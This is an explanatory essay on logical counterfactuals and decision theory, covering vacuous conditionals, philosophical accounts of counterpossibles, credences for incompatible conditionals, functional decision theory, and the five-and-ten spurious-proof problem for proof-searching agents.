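# Logical counterfactuals: assigning credences to conflicting conditionals that are all true

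## Why conflicting statements about an untaken action can all be true

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if some mathematically false sentence were true, such as "If 7 were even, 8 would be odd." These claims matter in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. An agent compares its options by considering what would happen if it took each of them, though it will take only one. If the agent and the world around it are both computer programs, then which option it takes is a mathematical fact, and any question about what would happen if it took a different one starts from a mathematical falsehood.

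People often hold degrees of belief, or credences, about mathematical facts. Nobody has computed the 10^100th digit of pi, and most people would put about one chance in ten on its being a 7, although nothing about that digit is random. If an agent does not take an action, standard logic counts both "if I did this, I would get 5" and "if I did this, I would get 10" as true, so the agent can't divide its credence between them as it would between competing claims about the digit. Much of the formal work on this problem began around 2010 on the forum LessWrong and continued at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley.

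### An agent inside a program

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, set the problem up with two short programs. In the notation he used later, A() is the agent's program, which returns an action, and U() is the universe program, which contains the agent and returns a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. Both programs are deterministic, neither takes any input, and A() has access to the source code of both. A universe program can be tiny. The one in *From halting oracles to modal logic* returns 10 for one action and 5 otherwise. If action 2 is the good one, it reads:

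```
U():
    if A() = 2: return 10
    else: return 5
```

A sensible agent returns 2 here. This is literally a fact of arithmetic. We can encode any program as a number, and any finished run of it too, since a run is a finite list of memory states, each following from the last by a fixed rule. "A() returns 2" then means that a number with certain checkable properties exists, and it is true or false in the same way as "there is a prime between 20 and 30".

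Treating the action as an input can lead an agent to pick the wrong action. Under this method, the agent replaces the call to A() with each candidate action in turn, runs the universe program, and keeps the action with the best result. A reader suggested this to Nesov (2010), whose *Controlling Constant Programs* contains a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the method fails. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a box if it expects the agent to take only that box (action 1), and nothing if it expects the agent to take a second box too (action 2). The second box always holds $1,000. In Nesov's variant, the predictor runs a different program, agent2(), which returns the same answer as A() but may look nothing like it. If the agent changes only the visible call to A(), taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead, whatever agent2() returns. But agents that take both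 boxes leave with $1,000, while agents that take one leave with $1,000,000.

So the outcome can depend on the action at places in the code where A() does not appear. Nesov concluded that the problem statement should not include this dependence. The agent has to reconstruct it by deducing sentences of the form A()=a → U()=u from the two source codes.

### What the arrow means

The arrow in X → Y is the material conditional, so the statement means "X is false or Y is true". X is the antecedent and Y is the consequent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals*, this reading was integral to Frege's logic of 1879, Russell named it material implication, and every logic textbook now contains it. It suits an agent that works by proof, because formal arithmetic has no other "if". It also works for the action that the agent takes, because when X is true, X → Y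 is true exactly when Y is.

When X is false, X → Y is true whatever Y is. Logicians call such a conditional vacuously true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* counts the inference from "not A" to "if A then B" among the "paradoxes of material implication".

Now take two rival conditionals, with the same antecedent and incompatible consequents:

- A()=1 → U()=5
- A()=1 → U()=10

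Both conditionals are true exactly when A()≠1. If A() returns anything other than 1, both are vacuously true. If it returns 1, they cannot both be true, because U() would have to return both 5 and 10, and a program returns only one value.

A person who reads the line "else: return 5" in the universe program above wants to say that the first conditional is right and the second wrong. But both are true, and so is A()=1 → U()=1,000,000. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev gave the example that, in a deterministic universe, it is true that a different action would have made Santa appear. He added that in a computable universe these silly conditionals are provable as well as true. An agent therefore cannot exclude them by requiring proof.

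### What arithmetic can prove about the agent

Such proofs usually use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it. A sentence is provable in PA if it is the last formula of some proof. The length of a proof is the number of symbols or bits in it. Comparing lengths requires a fixed proof system, because changing the system can make some proofs longer without changing others.

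PA is consistent if there is no sentence X for which it proves both X and not-X. An inconsistent theory is useless because it proves every sentence. A sound theory proves only truths about the natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory may still prove falsehoods. Slepnev at first confused the two properties in his 2011 post, where the agent takes any action that its theory proves it will not take. He wrote that such a proof would make the theory inconsistent, and a reader pointed out that it would only make the theory unsound. The theory would be inconsistent only if it also proved that the agent takes the action.

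If an ordinary program halts, PA can always prove which actions it does not take. For example, if A() returns 2, writing out the whole run gives a proof that A()=2, and A()≠1 follows. The only obstacle is the proof's length. An agent that searches all proofs up to some length has a run far longer than that limit, so it never inspects this particular proof.

Two theorems set limits on what PA proves about itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, PA does not prove that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem concerns sentences of the form "if PA proves X, then X". One might expect PA to prove all of these, as they only express confidence in its own proofs. It does not: if PA proves "if PA proves X, then X", then PA proves X itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about,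 write it with a box for "is provable":

□(□X → X) → □X

Gödel's theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where X is a contradiction. "If PA proves a contradiction, then the contradiction holds" means that PA is consistent, and by Löb's theorem PA proves its own consistency only if it proves a contradiction. Spurious proofs also arise from Löb's theorem. They are valid proofs about the result of an action that work by showing that the agent does not take it.

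### Why the rivals look exclusive

A()=1 → U()=5 and A()=1 → U()=10 are compatible, but everyone's first reaction is to treat them as alternatives, partly because people evaluate an option by supposing that they take it. On the supposition that A()=1, the outcomes U()=5 and U()=10 exclude each other. Someone who derived both outcomes would conclude that the supposition is impossible, not that the option yields both 5 and 10. Formally, the two conditionals together imply that A()=1 leads to a contradiction, and hence that A()≠1.

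An agent that has not yet decided what to do also cannot prove that it won't take a given action. Slepnev's 2010 agent searches for proofs of sentences A()=a → U()=u up to a maximum length, picks the largest u it finds, and returns the corresponding a. Suppose this search found both conflicting statements about an action, and the length limit left room for a few more lines of proof.

1. The search would then also yield A()≠1.
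2. From A()≠1 it would yield A()=1 → U()=u for an arbitrarily high u.
3. The agent, which goes for the highest u, would return 1.
4. PA can replay the run, so PA would prove A()=1 alongside A()≠1 and be inconsistent.

If PA is consistent, none of this happens, and the agent finds at most one payoff for each action (leaving aside proofs that only just fit under the length limit). Nesov said that consequences "appear consistent". Most of the conditionals the agent proves are vacuous, but it cannot prove which ones. In his Newcomb example, the agent takes one box, so the universe program returns 1,000,000 and the sentence "the universe program returns 1,000" is false. Yet in the agent's reasoning, 1,000 is the only payoff for taking both boxes.

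A reader of Slepnev's post asked why the agent, having proved that one box pays $1,000,000 and two boxes pay $1,000, cannot go on to prove that it will take one box. That proof would refute the other action and bring on the explosion. The reader concluded that this inference needs a further premise, that no proof of a still higher payoff for two boxes will turn up. That premise depends on the consistency of PA, and by Gödel's theorem PA does not prove its own consistency. The agent's ignorance of its own action therefore does not come from missing information. Slepnev stressed that the agent has the full source code and as much processor time as it needs.

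The protection covers only an agent that reasons about itself. An outside observer with more time can run A(), find that it returns 2, and prove both conflicting statements about action 1 in a few lines. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows how this can mislead a procedure that searches for proofs about what a program's best policy would have been. In its example, the program always returns Low, and the environment pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. The procedure may therefore name Med as the best choice.

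I think the exclusivity comes from the agent's position, not from the sentences themselves.

 

### What a coherent prior does with the rivals

An agent that cannot prove what an action leads to might still assign credences to the possible outcomes. Slepnev (2013), in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, considered conditionals such as A()=1 → U()=1 and A()=1 → U()=2, "assumed to be mutually exclusive", and wanted their probabilities to sum to 1. The obvious source of these probabilities is a logical prior, which assigns credences to mathematical sentences before anyone has worked out the relevant facts. One would naturally require the prior to be coherent, meaning it obeys the probability axioms and respects all logical implications.

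Suppose U() is too long to work through and can return only 5 or 10. The prior assigns a credence of 0.1 to A()=1 and 0.08 to A()=1 together with U()=5. That leaves 0.02 for A()=1 together with U()=10.

| Case | Credence | A()=1 → U()=5 | A()=1 → U()=10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A()=1 and U()=5 | 0.08 | true | false |
| A()=1 and U()=10 | 0.02 | false | true |
| A()≠1 | 0.90 | true | true |

A conditional's credence is the sum of the probabilities of the rows in which it is true. The first conditional gets 0.08 + 0.90 = 0.98 and the second gets 0.02 + 0.90 = 0.92. These credences sum to 1.90, which is coherent because the two conditionals are compatible, and the prior assigns probability 0.90 to both being true.

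The general rule takes two lines. Let X be the antecedent, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be two outcomes of which exactly one occurs. X → Y₁ fails only when X holds together with Y₂, and the other way round, so

P(X → Y₁) + P(X → Y₂) = [1 − P(X and Y₂)] + [1 − P(X and Y₁)] = 2 − P(X).

The credences in the two conditionals sum to 1 only if the agent is certain to take the action. As the action becomes less likely, both credences approach 1, so their sum approaches 2.

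These numbers are no use for choosing an action. Suppose the agent weights each payoff by the credence of its conditional. Action 1 then scores 0.98 × 5 + 0.92 × 10 = 14.1, which is more than the universe program can ever return. Suppose also that action 2 is the only alternative, with credence 0.9 and a certain payoff of 10. Its conditionals get credence 1 for the payoff of 10 and 0.1 for the payoff of 5, so it scores 10.5 and loses to action 1. The agent would favour action 1 largely because it was unlikely to take it. Dividing action 1's credences by their sum does not fix the method, because 0.98/1.90 and 0.92/1.90 are about 0.52 and 0.48, and the prior's four-to-one odds in favour of the payoff of 5 almost disappear.

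Rewarding the prior for accuracy does not help either. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a universe that pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an "evil" probability function that gives 99 per cent to "action 1 pays 1" and 99 per cent to "action 2 pays 5". An agent that trusts this function takes action 2 and receives 5. The first statement is then vacuously true, because the agent does not take action 1, and the second is true as well. A test that penalises credence in false statements therefore does not penalise the function for either one.

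### Conditional probability and its breakdown

The problem in the table comes from the bottom row, which adds 0.90 to the probability of both conflicting conditionals. The natural fix is to drop that row and rescale the rest. This gives the conditional probability, P(Y|X) = P(X and Y)/P(X), which is 0.08/0.1 = 0.8 for the outcome 5 and 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 for the outcome 10. The two sum to 1, and action 1 now scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, below the 10 for action 2.

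The probability of the material conditional and the conditional probability are fair prices for different bets. A ticket on the material conditional A()=1 → U()=5 pays $1 if the conditional is true. It is worth 98 cents, 90 of which come from the 90% chance that the agent doesn't take action 1. A ticket on the conditional probability pays $1 if the agent takes action 1 and gets 5, pays nothing if it takes action 1 and gets 10, and refunds the purchase price otherwise. Its fair price q satisfies q = 0.08 + 0.90q, so q is 80 cents.

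*Probability, Evidential Support, and the Logic of Conditionals* (Crupi and Iacona, 2021) recounts a similar move in the philosophy of language, from the material analysis of ordinary "if" sentences to the conditional probability of the consequent given the antecedent, though Crupi and Iacona think evidential support does better. In decision theory, Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets it would accept that together guarantee a loss. Arguments from bets are limited, though, because if the agent is certain not to take the action, every bet conditional on the action is called off and nobody can lose money on one.

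The formula also breaks once the agent has proved A()≠1, because P(A()=1) is then 0, and so is the probability of A()=1 together with any outcome. As Demski and Garrabrant show, the conditional probability becomes 0/0. A fully coherent prior that is certain of PA's axioms has this problem from the start, because PA proves A()≠a for every action a that a halting agent does not take. Only a reasoner that had not drawn all the consequences of arithmetic, or that had some doubt about the axioms, could assign the 0.1 in the example.

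One could keep the antecedent's probability above zero by making the agent a little uncertain about what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein find this unsatisfactory. They describe an agent that is almost sure to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has been hit and would pay a significant sum to be reset. The conditional probability is well defined but misleading, because it mixes the effects of the action with the circumstances that would have led to it. When the credence in the antecedent is tiny, nearly all of it can come from those circumstances.

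Soares and Fallenstein also note that the zero reappears when one tries to turn a proof-searching agent into one that maximises expected utility. They ask which laws of logic a deterministic program would violate if it returned a different output, and how the violation would affect other programs, but they are not sure the question is meaningful. Replacing the material conditional with the "would" conditional of ordinary speech is not enough either. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* explains that, on the orthodox account of "would" conditionals, two opposite claims about what would follow from an impossibility are both true.

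## Philosophers on conditionals with impossible antecedents

"If whales were fish, they would behave differently" and "If whales were fish, they would behave just as they do" seem to conflict. Williamson opens *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* with a similar pair. Whales are mammals by nature and could not have been fish, so both sentences are counterpossibles, which are "would" conditionals with impossible antecedents. On the most popular account of such conditionals, both are true.

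The antecedent of a counterpossible could not have held under any circumstances. This impossibility does not depend on what anyone knows. We know that thinking exists, but the universe could have been lifeless, so "If thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished" has a possible antecedent and is false. Philosophers usually count false mathematical statements as impossible, and "A() returns 1" is also impossible if the program A() in fact returns 2.

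### Truth at the closest worlds

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, by their similarity to the actual world. A "would" conditional is true if its consequent holds at all the closest worlds where its antecedent holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of Ann, who would win a race if she were an Olympic athlete but might lose if she were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg. This is possible because the closest worlds with the broken leg are further from the actual world, and she loses in them. The material conditional does not allow this, because if X → Y is true, it stays true whatever one adds to X.

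An impossible antecedent holds at no possible world, so there is no closest world where the antecedent holds and the consequent fails, and the conditional counts as true. This may look like a convention that one could drop, but Williamson derives it from two modest assumptions:

1. Assume that the truth of "if A were so, B would be so" depends only on which worlds make A true, and at which of those worlds B is true as well.
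2. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, whatever B is. All counterpossibles therefore have the same truth value.
3. Assume also that "if A were so, A would be so" is always true.
4. Some counterpossibles have this form, so all counterpossibles are true.

Lewis argued separately that every conditional with a self-contradictory antecedent is true. When people reason under a supposition, they accept whatever follows logically from what they have already accepted, and everything follows from a contradiction. The argument extends to A()=1 if the agent may use arithmetic under the supposition, because arithmetic refutes A()=1.

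Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles are true, and its opponents are called non-vacuists. Vacuism allows counterpossibles to be useful and have content, but it implies, for example, that "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true. Critics point out that Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof of the theorem by citing this sentence. Williamson agrees, but he says that a proof can't use a true sentence until someone has established it. He compares counterpossibles with "Every golden mountain is in Africa", which is true because there are no golden mountains. "Every golden mountain is a valley" is true for the same reason, though it sounds absurd. Logicians took centuries to accept such sentences as true, and Williamson expects a similar adjustment for counterpossibles.

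### Why the whale sentences seem to conflict

If both whale sentences are true, we need to explain why nearly everyone hears a conflict between them. Williamson's explanation starts from how people judge conditionals. They suppose the antecedent, judge the consequent under that supposition, and give the whole conditional the same verdict. One of his examples concerns the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which is impossible. Asked whether sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, people imagine Hobbes in his room and the children far away, and answer that the children would not have cared. They then reject the claim that the children would have cared, without considering that the construction is impossible.

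This habit yields a rule of thumb that two conditionals with the same antecedent are inconsistent if their consequents are. Williamson cites psychological experiments in which people reason this way. The rule fails only when the antecedent is impossible, because then both conditionals are true. Such antecedents are rare in daily life. The rule would also explain why the conditionals about A()=1 seem to conflict.

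Williamson's best evidence that the rule of thumb can fail comes from proofs by contradiction. Let p! be the product of all whole numbers from 1 to p. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. It would also be composite, because it would be larger than the largest prime. The proof that there is no largest prime needs both conditionals, but someone who followed the rule would have to reject one of them.

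According to Williamson, when an impossible antecedent implies both a statement and its negation, people accept whichever conclusion they reach first and reject the other before they have time to reach it. For example, most people immediately reject "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too," because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But a longer, equally valid deduction leads to the opposite answer. Since 288 is a multiple of 3, if 289 were one too, their difference, 1, would be a multiple of 3, and so would every whole number, including 290.

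If vacuism is right, "would" conditionals are no better than material ones for choosing an action. An agent has to rank them by something other than truth, such as whether it can prove them or how quickly it reaches them. Williamson's race shows that people already rank conditionals in a similar way, but not that the first conclusion they reach is a good guide to action. Williamson regards the resulting rejections of conditionals as mistakes.

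### Unsolvable problems that would solve others

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, describes the debate as an impasse between intuitive judgements and theoretical virtues. To get past it, he looks for counterpossibles in an established science, and finds them in relative computability theory, which compares the difficulty of problems that no algorithm can solve. A problem is decidable if some mechanical procedure always gives the right yes-or-no answer after finitely many steps. Jenny's case uses three undecidable problems:

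- The validity problem asks whether a given formula of predicate logic is logically valid.
- The halting problem asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.
- The problem of arithmetical truth asks whether a given sentence of arithmetic is true.

Logicians use oracle machines to compare the difficulty of problems that no computer can solve. An oracle machine is a Turing machine (an idealised computer) connected to a device, the oracle, that correctly answers every question about one chosen problem. With an oracle for the validity problem, a machine can solve the halting problem, so the halting problem is "reducible" to the validity problem. Arithmetical truth is much harder, and no machine can settle it with that oracle.

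Textbooks introduce this relation with conditionals. In his 1958 textbook, Martin Davis asks, "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" Jenny counts "If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be too" as true, and "If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be too" as false. The antecedent is impossible because no algorithm decides validity, and algorithms are abstract objects, which on the usual view exist necessarily or not at all.

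Vacuism makes both sentences true. If vacuism is right and reducibility means what the textbook conditionals express, every undecidable problem is reducible to every other, and the theory has nothing to study beyond the division between decidable and undecidable problems. Jenny thinks philosophers should be humble enough not to claim that an established science has no subject.

A vacuist might answer that the logicians' conditionals are really material conditionals. Jenny replies that they behave like the sentences about Ann's race, because adding to the antecedent can make a true one false. For example, it is true that if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable and arithmetical truth still would not be. Adding "and arithmetical truth were decidable" to the antecedent makes the sentence false, but no addition to the antecedent can make a true material conditional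 false.

A more promising approach is to replace the impossible algorithm with something possible. Perhaps the logicians mean only that someone who somehow received all the answers about validity could work out the answers about halting. Jenny accepts that this definition gives the right results but denies that our understanding of reducibility begins with it. In his 1967 textbook, Hartley Rogers first explains reducibility informally with an "if", then tries a narrower formal definition, shows that it misses some cases, and finally adopts oracle machines. Readers could see that the narrower definition was inadequate only if they already understood the informal notion.

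Williamson notes that all standard mathematical reasoning can do without "would" conditionals, which suggests a defence of vacuism. A vacuist can define the subject with oracle machines and attribute the textbook judgements to the rule of thumb. On this account, logicians suppose that validity is decidable, see that arithmetical truth would still be undecidable, and wrongly reject the conditional. The theorems are unaffected because the error is only in the informal commentary. Jenny's evidence is strong on how people learn the subject but weaker on what its theorems need, and Jenny concedes that the oracle definition works. Still, the vacuist has to say that experts are systematically wrong about sentences they use to teach the subject.

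### Impossible worlds and how to rank them

Most non-vacuists keep the idea of closeness between worlds and add impossible worlds, which represent ways things could not have been. A common version treats an impossible world as a set of sentences that may contradict one another and need not include everything that follows from them. Hobbes squares the circle at some of these worlds. If the children do not care at the closest of those, then "If Hobbes had squared the circle, the children would have cared" is false, which is what most people think it is.

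It is hard to say which impossible worlds are close. If these worlds are sets of sentences, whales can be fish that behave differently in one world and fish that behave as whales do now in another. Logic alone doesn't determine which is closer. Williamson discusses a rule by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, on which the closer world has fewer sentences that conflict with the relevant background facts. If two worlds tie, the closer one preserves more of the implications that a speaker could recognise by reasoning alone. Williamson doubts that counting gives a useful measure when both worlds contain infinitely many sentences. He also finds it implausible that closeness should work so differently for impossible worlds, since people seem to judge conditionals with possible and impossible antecedents in the same way.

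Proofs by contradiction make the problem worse. In such a proof, a mathematician shows that a subtle impossibility would lead to an obvious absurdity. Non-vacuists make conditionals of this form false by appealing to worlds where the impossibility holds and the absurdity does not, but the mathematician needs these conditionals to be true. Non-vacuists can reply that closeness depends on context, so that we hold logic and arithmetic fixed in a proof but not in a remark about Hobbes. Williamson answers that the argument about the largest prime stays compelling even when its conclusion is absurd, which is where one would expect the context to shift.

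Jenny ranks worlds by an order that mathematicians had already found, rather than by counting sentences. Logicians group equally difficult problems into classes called Turing degrees, and Jenny builds each of his worlds from a collection of these classes, which represent the problems decidable there. A world is further from the actual one if more problems are decidable in it. At the closest world where the validity problem is decidable, so is the halting problem, but arithmetical truth is not. This gives the right answers, but only because the reducibility relation that orders the worlds already contains them.

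Jenny's construction would be hard to extend to an agent's actions. In his worlds, classical logic holds and only the Church–Turing thesis fails, the claim that a Turing machine can decide whatever any algorithm can. A world where A() returns 1 has to depart further and violate arithmetic, because the program's finite run shows that A()=1 is false. Jenny does not say how to rank such worlds, and in his system all conditionals with contradictory antecedents are still true.

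Unlike vacuism, non-vacuism allows there to be a fact about which outcome would follow from an action the agent does not take. But the agent's choice then depends on how worlds are ranked by closeness. In Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, suppose that A() and the predictor's program agent2() both in fact return 1, so that the agent takes one box and receives $1,000,000. At a world that changes only A()'s answer, the agent takes both boxes and receives $1,001,000. At a world that changes both answers, it receives $1,000. The agent should take both boxes if the first world is closer, and one box if the second is. Both worlds are impossible, and "change as little as possible" does not determine which is closer, because the first preserves agent2()'s answer and the second preserves the agreement between the programs.

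The August 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry still treats the ranking of impossible worlds as an open problem. It also discusses whether an impossible world can ever be closer than a possible one, and which principles of reasoning with "would" still hold once such worlds are allowed. It cites Ruth Byrne's experiments, published in 2024, as a test of the vacuists' explanations of why some counterpossibles sound false.

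### A decision theory that needs counterpossibles

Some decision theorists need an account of counterpossibles before philosophers agree on one. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), argue that a decision theory for generally intelligent agents embedded in their environment requires counterpossibles. Functional decision theory (FDT), developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explicitly relies on them. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) contrasts FDT with two older theories, evidential and causal decision theory. An evidential decision theorist picks the action that would be the best news, and a causal decision theorist picks the action with the best effects. A follower of FDT picks the output of its decision algorithm that has the best effects across every instance of that algorithm.

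Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), sets out the calculation. In simplified notation, the value of an action a is

FDT(a) = Σₛ P(s ‖ δ outputs a) × V(a, s)

Here δ is the mathematical function that represents the agent's decision algorithm, s ranges over states of the world, and V(a, s) is the utility of taking a in state s. P(s ‖ X) is the agent's credence that s would hold if X were true. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor would match the algorithm's output with probability 0.99. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box. But δ has only one output in this situation, so one of the two calculations assumes something mathematically impossible.

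Yudkowsky and Soares call this "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT" (causal decision theory). Kocurek reports that Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also concede that FDT needs a more developed theory of counterpossibles to succeed. They treat the missing theory as work still to do and recommend FDT without it.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report he later published, Schwarz argues that the account is wrong. One of his worries, in Kocurek's reconstruction, is that credences under an impossible supposition might not be probabilities. If we suppose that A and not-A both hold, each should get credence 1, but the probability axioms require the two credences to sum to 1. Williamson raises the same difficulty against equating credence in a counterpossible with credence under a supposition. He adds that treating conditional probabilities as basic,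 instead of defining them by division, does not help, because a statement and its negation would still both get conditional probability 1 if no point in the probability space makes the antecedent true. He thinks weakening the axioms just to accommodate counterpossibles would not be worthwhile.

Kocurek responds by separating two uses of words like "not". The theorist's "not" always works classically, and the probability axioms apply to it. The agent's "not" can change its meaning under a strange supposition. The agent can then give credence 1 to what it calls "A and not-A", while the theorist's contradiction keeps probability 0. This removes the clash with the axioms, but it does not determine what credences the agent should have.

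He also argues that most human agents don't need counterpossibles. They can read "my decision algorithm" as a description of whichever algorithm they happen to use. They could have used a different one, so "If my decision algorithm had chosen both boxes" has a possible antecedent. On this reading, a follower of FDT still takes one box. The reading helps less if the agent knows its own source code and is certain that it would be running the same function whatever that function returned. Kocurek thinks this may be true of artificial agents, and Slepnev set up A() this way.

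Such an agent still needs a way to learn which counterpossibles hold. Researchers have methods for discovering causes, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no equivalent for dependence between mathematical facts. Kocurek suggests that an agent could consider other interpretations of the terms in the antecedent and check whether the consequent holds under them. An agent in Nesov's problem could reinterpret "A()" alone or together with "agent2()". Kocurek says context determines which interpretations are reasonable, but gives no general rule for choosing between them.

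## An agent that acts on proofs: the five-and-ten problem

Slepnev's 2010 agent searches for proofs about its options and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. It needs neither credences nor a theory of counterpossibles. The conditional about the action it takes is informative because the agent makes the antecedent true. A reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* pointed out that this argument does not extend to the other actions. If the agent returns 2, then "if it had returned 1, the payoff would have been 5" has no clear meaning except that the search found a proof of the matching conditional.

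The rule is a simple form of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) describes Dai's agent as choosing between policies, which assign an action to every possible observation. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, given that its algorithm always follows that policy. In the problems below the agent observes nothing, so a policy is just an action. Proof-based UDT uses provable conditionals instead of expected utilities.

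A proof-based agent doesn't need to know where it appears in the universe program. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Since both players run the same program, PA proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, and the agent cooperates. An agent that held the other player's choice fixed would defect, because if the other player cooperates with probability p, the agent expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting.

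But "search for proofs" doesn't specify what order to search in or when to stop. With some choices of order and stopping point, the agent gets a trivial problem wrong.

### Why the agent takes the $5

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about the money. Demski and Garrabrant describe this five-and-ten problem with two programs, which read roughly as follows:

```
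U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5: return 5

A():
    search for a long time for proofs of
        "(A()=5 → U()=x) and (A()=10 → U()=y)"
        where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    else: return 10
```

The agent takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 is better. If the search is long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the $10 is worth more. Let S be the sentence "(A()=5 → U()=5) and (A()=10 → U()=0)".

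1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. The search then finds a proof with x > y, so A() returns 5.
3. U() therefore returns 5, and A()=5 → U()=5 is true.
4. A()=10 is false, so A()=10 → U()=0 is true. This is the vacuous step. The conditional is true only because the agent does not take the $10, and no line of the universe program returns 0.
5. Both halves of S are true. The reasoning so far used only the two source codes, so PA can reproduce it. PA therefore proves "if PA proves S, then S".
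6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
7. The search finds a proof with x > y, and the agent takes the $5.

The argument is valid by Löb's theorem, although it looks circular. Further thought doesn't help the agent, because S is true. PA also proves the natural conditional A()=10 → U()=10. Together with S, this implies only that the agent does not take the $10, which is correct.

Even if PA proves S, a real search might stop before finding the proof if it is long. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed, so the problem isn't confined to idealised agents.

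Slepnev's 2010 agent is harder to mislead in this way, because if it proved that it won't take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 has enormous payoffs. The agent above stops at the first proof in favour of the $5 and ignores every proof in favour of the $10. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 the default and the $5 the response to a proof.

No real agent is sure of its surroundings, but a little uncertainty often would not solve the problem. An agent that is 95 per cent certain that it faces the five-and-ten problem can find the same spurious proof when it reasons about that case.

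### The order of the search

A fairer agent would accept any proof about the payoffs and take the action with the higher proven payoff. Its choice depends on which proofs it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because it can prove both payoffs from the universe program in a few lines.

This works less well when the universe program is complicated. Slepnev noted in 2012 that adding a long computation to the branch that returns 10 lengthens the natural proof, which has to include the steps of the computation. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it shows that the agent never reaches that branch. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first.

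Slepnev made this point in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. In the main example, an agent receives a proof from another program, Q(). If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. Q() goes through all possible proofs but returns only a proof that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, Q() finds it, the agent takes action 1, and the claim about other actions becomes vacuously true, so by Löb's theorem the proof does exist.

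The agent checks the proof, finds no mistake, and gets 5 instead of 10. So a guarantee that every proof is valid does not protect the agent. In the discussion of his 2010 post, Slepnev had suggested that a more realistic agent might accept proofs from outside, such as from books on game theory. The 2012 example shows that such an agent would also have to trust how its source selects proofs.

### What a halting oracle adds

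One way to stop short proofs from crowding out long ones is to remove the limit on proof length. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev called the limit a "magic constant" because nothing in the universe program determines what it should be. A halting oracle determines whether any given program will stop. A program that searches for a PA proof of a sentence stops exactly when one exists, so the agent can use the oracle to learn whether PA proves the sentence.

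With the oracle, the agent finds a proof whenever one exists, so the lengths of proofs no longer matter. Benson-Tilsen studied an agent that goes through a list of possible payoffs for each action in order, asking the oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff. It records the first payoff for which the answer is yes, then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. In a tie, it takes the action with the higher number, which in this problem means the $10 note.

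If PA proves that the agent does not take an action, it proves every payoff for that action, and the agent records whichever payoff it asks about first. Otherwise, it records the true payoff. Benson-Tilsen used this to predict the agent's choice from the true payoffs and the first entry on each list. Applied to the five-and-ten problem, the result gives:

| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | Note taken |
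|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

The first row repeats the earlier failure. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent then records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it takes the $5 and leaves the $10. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent doesn't take the $10.

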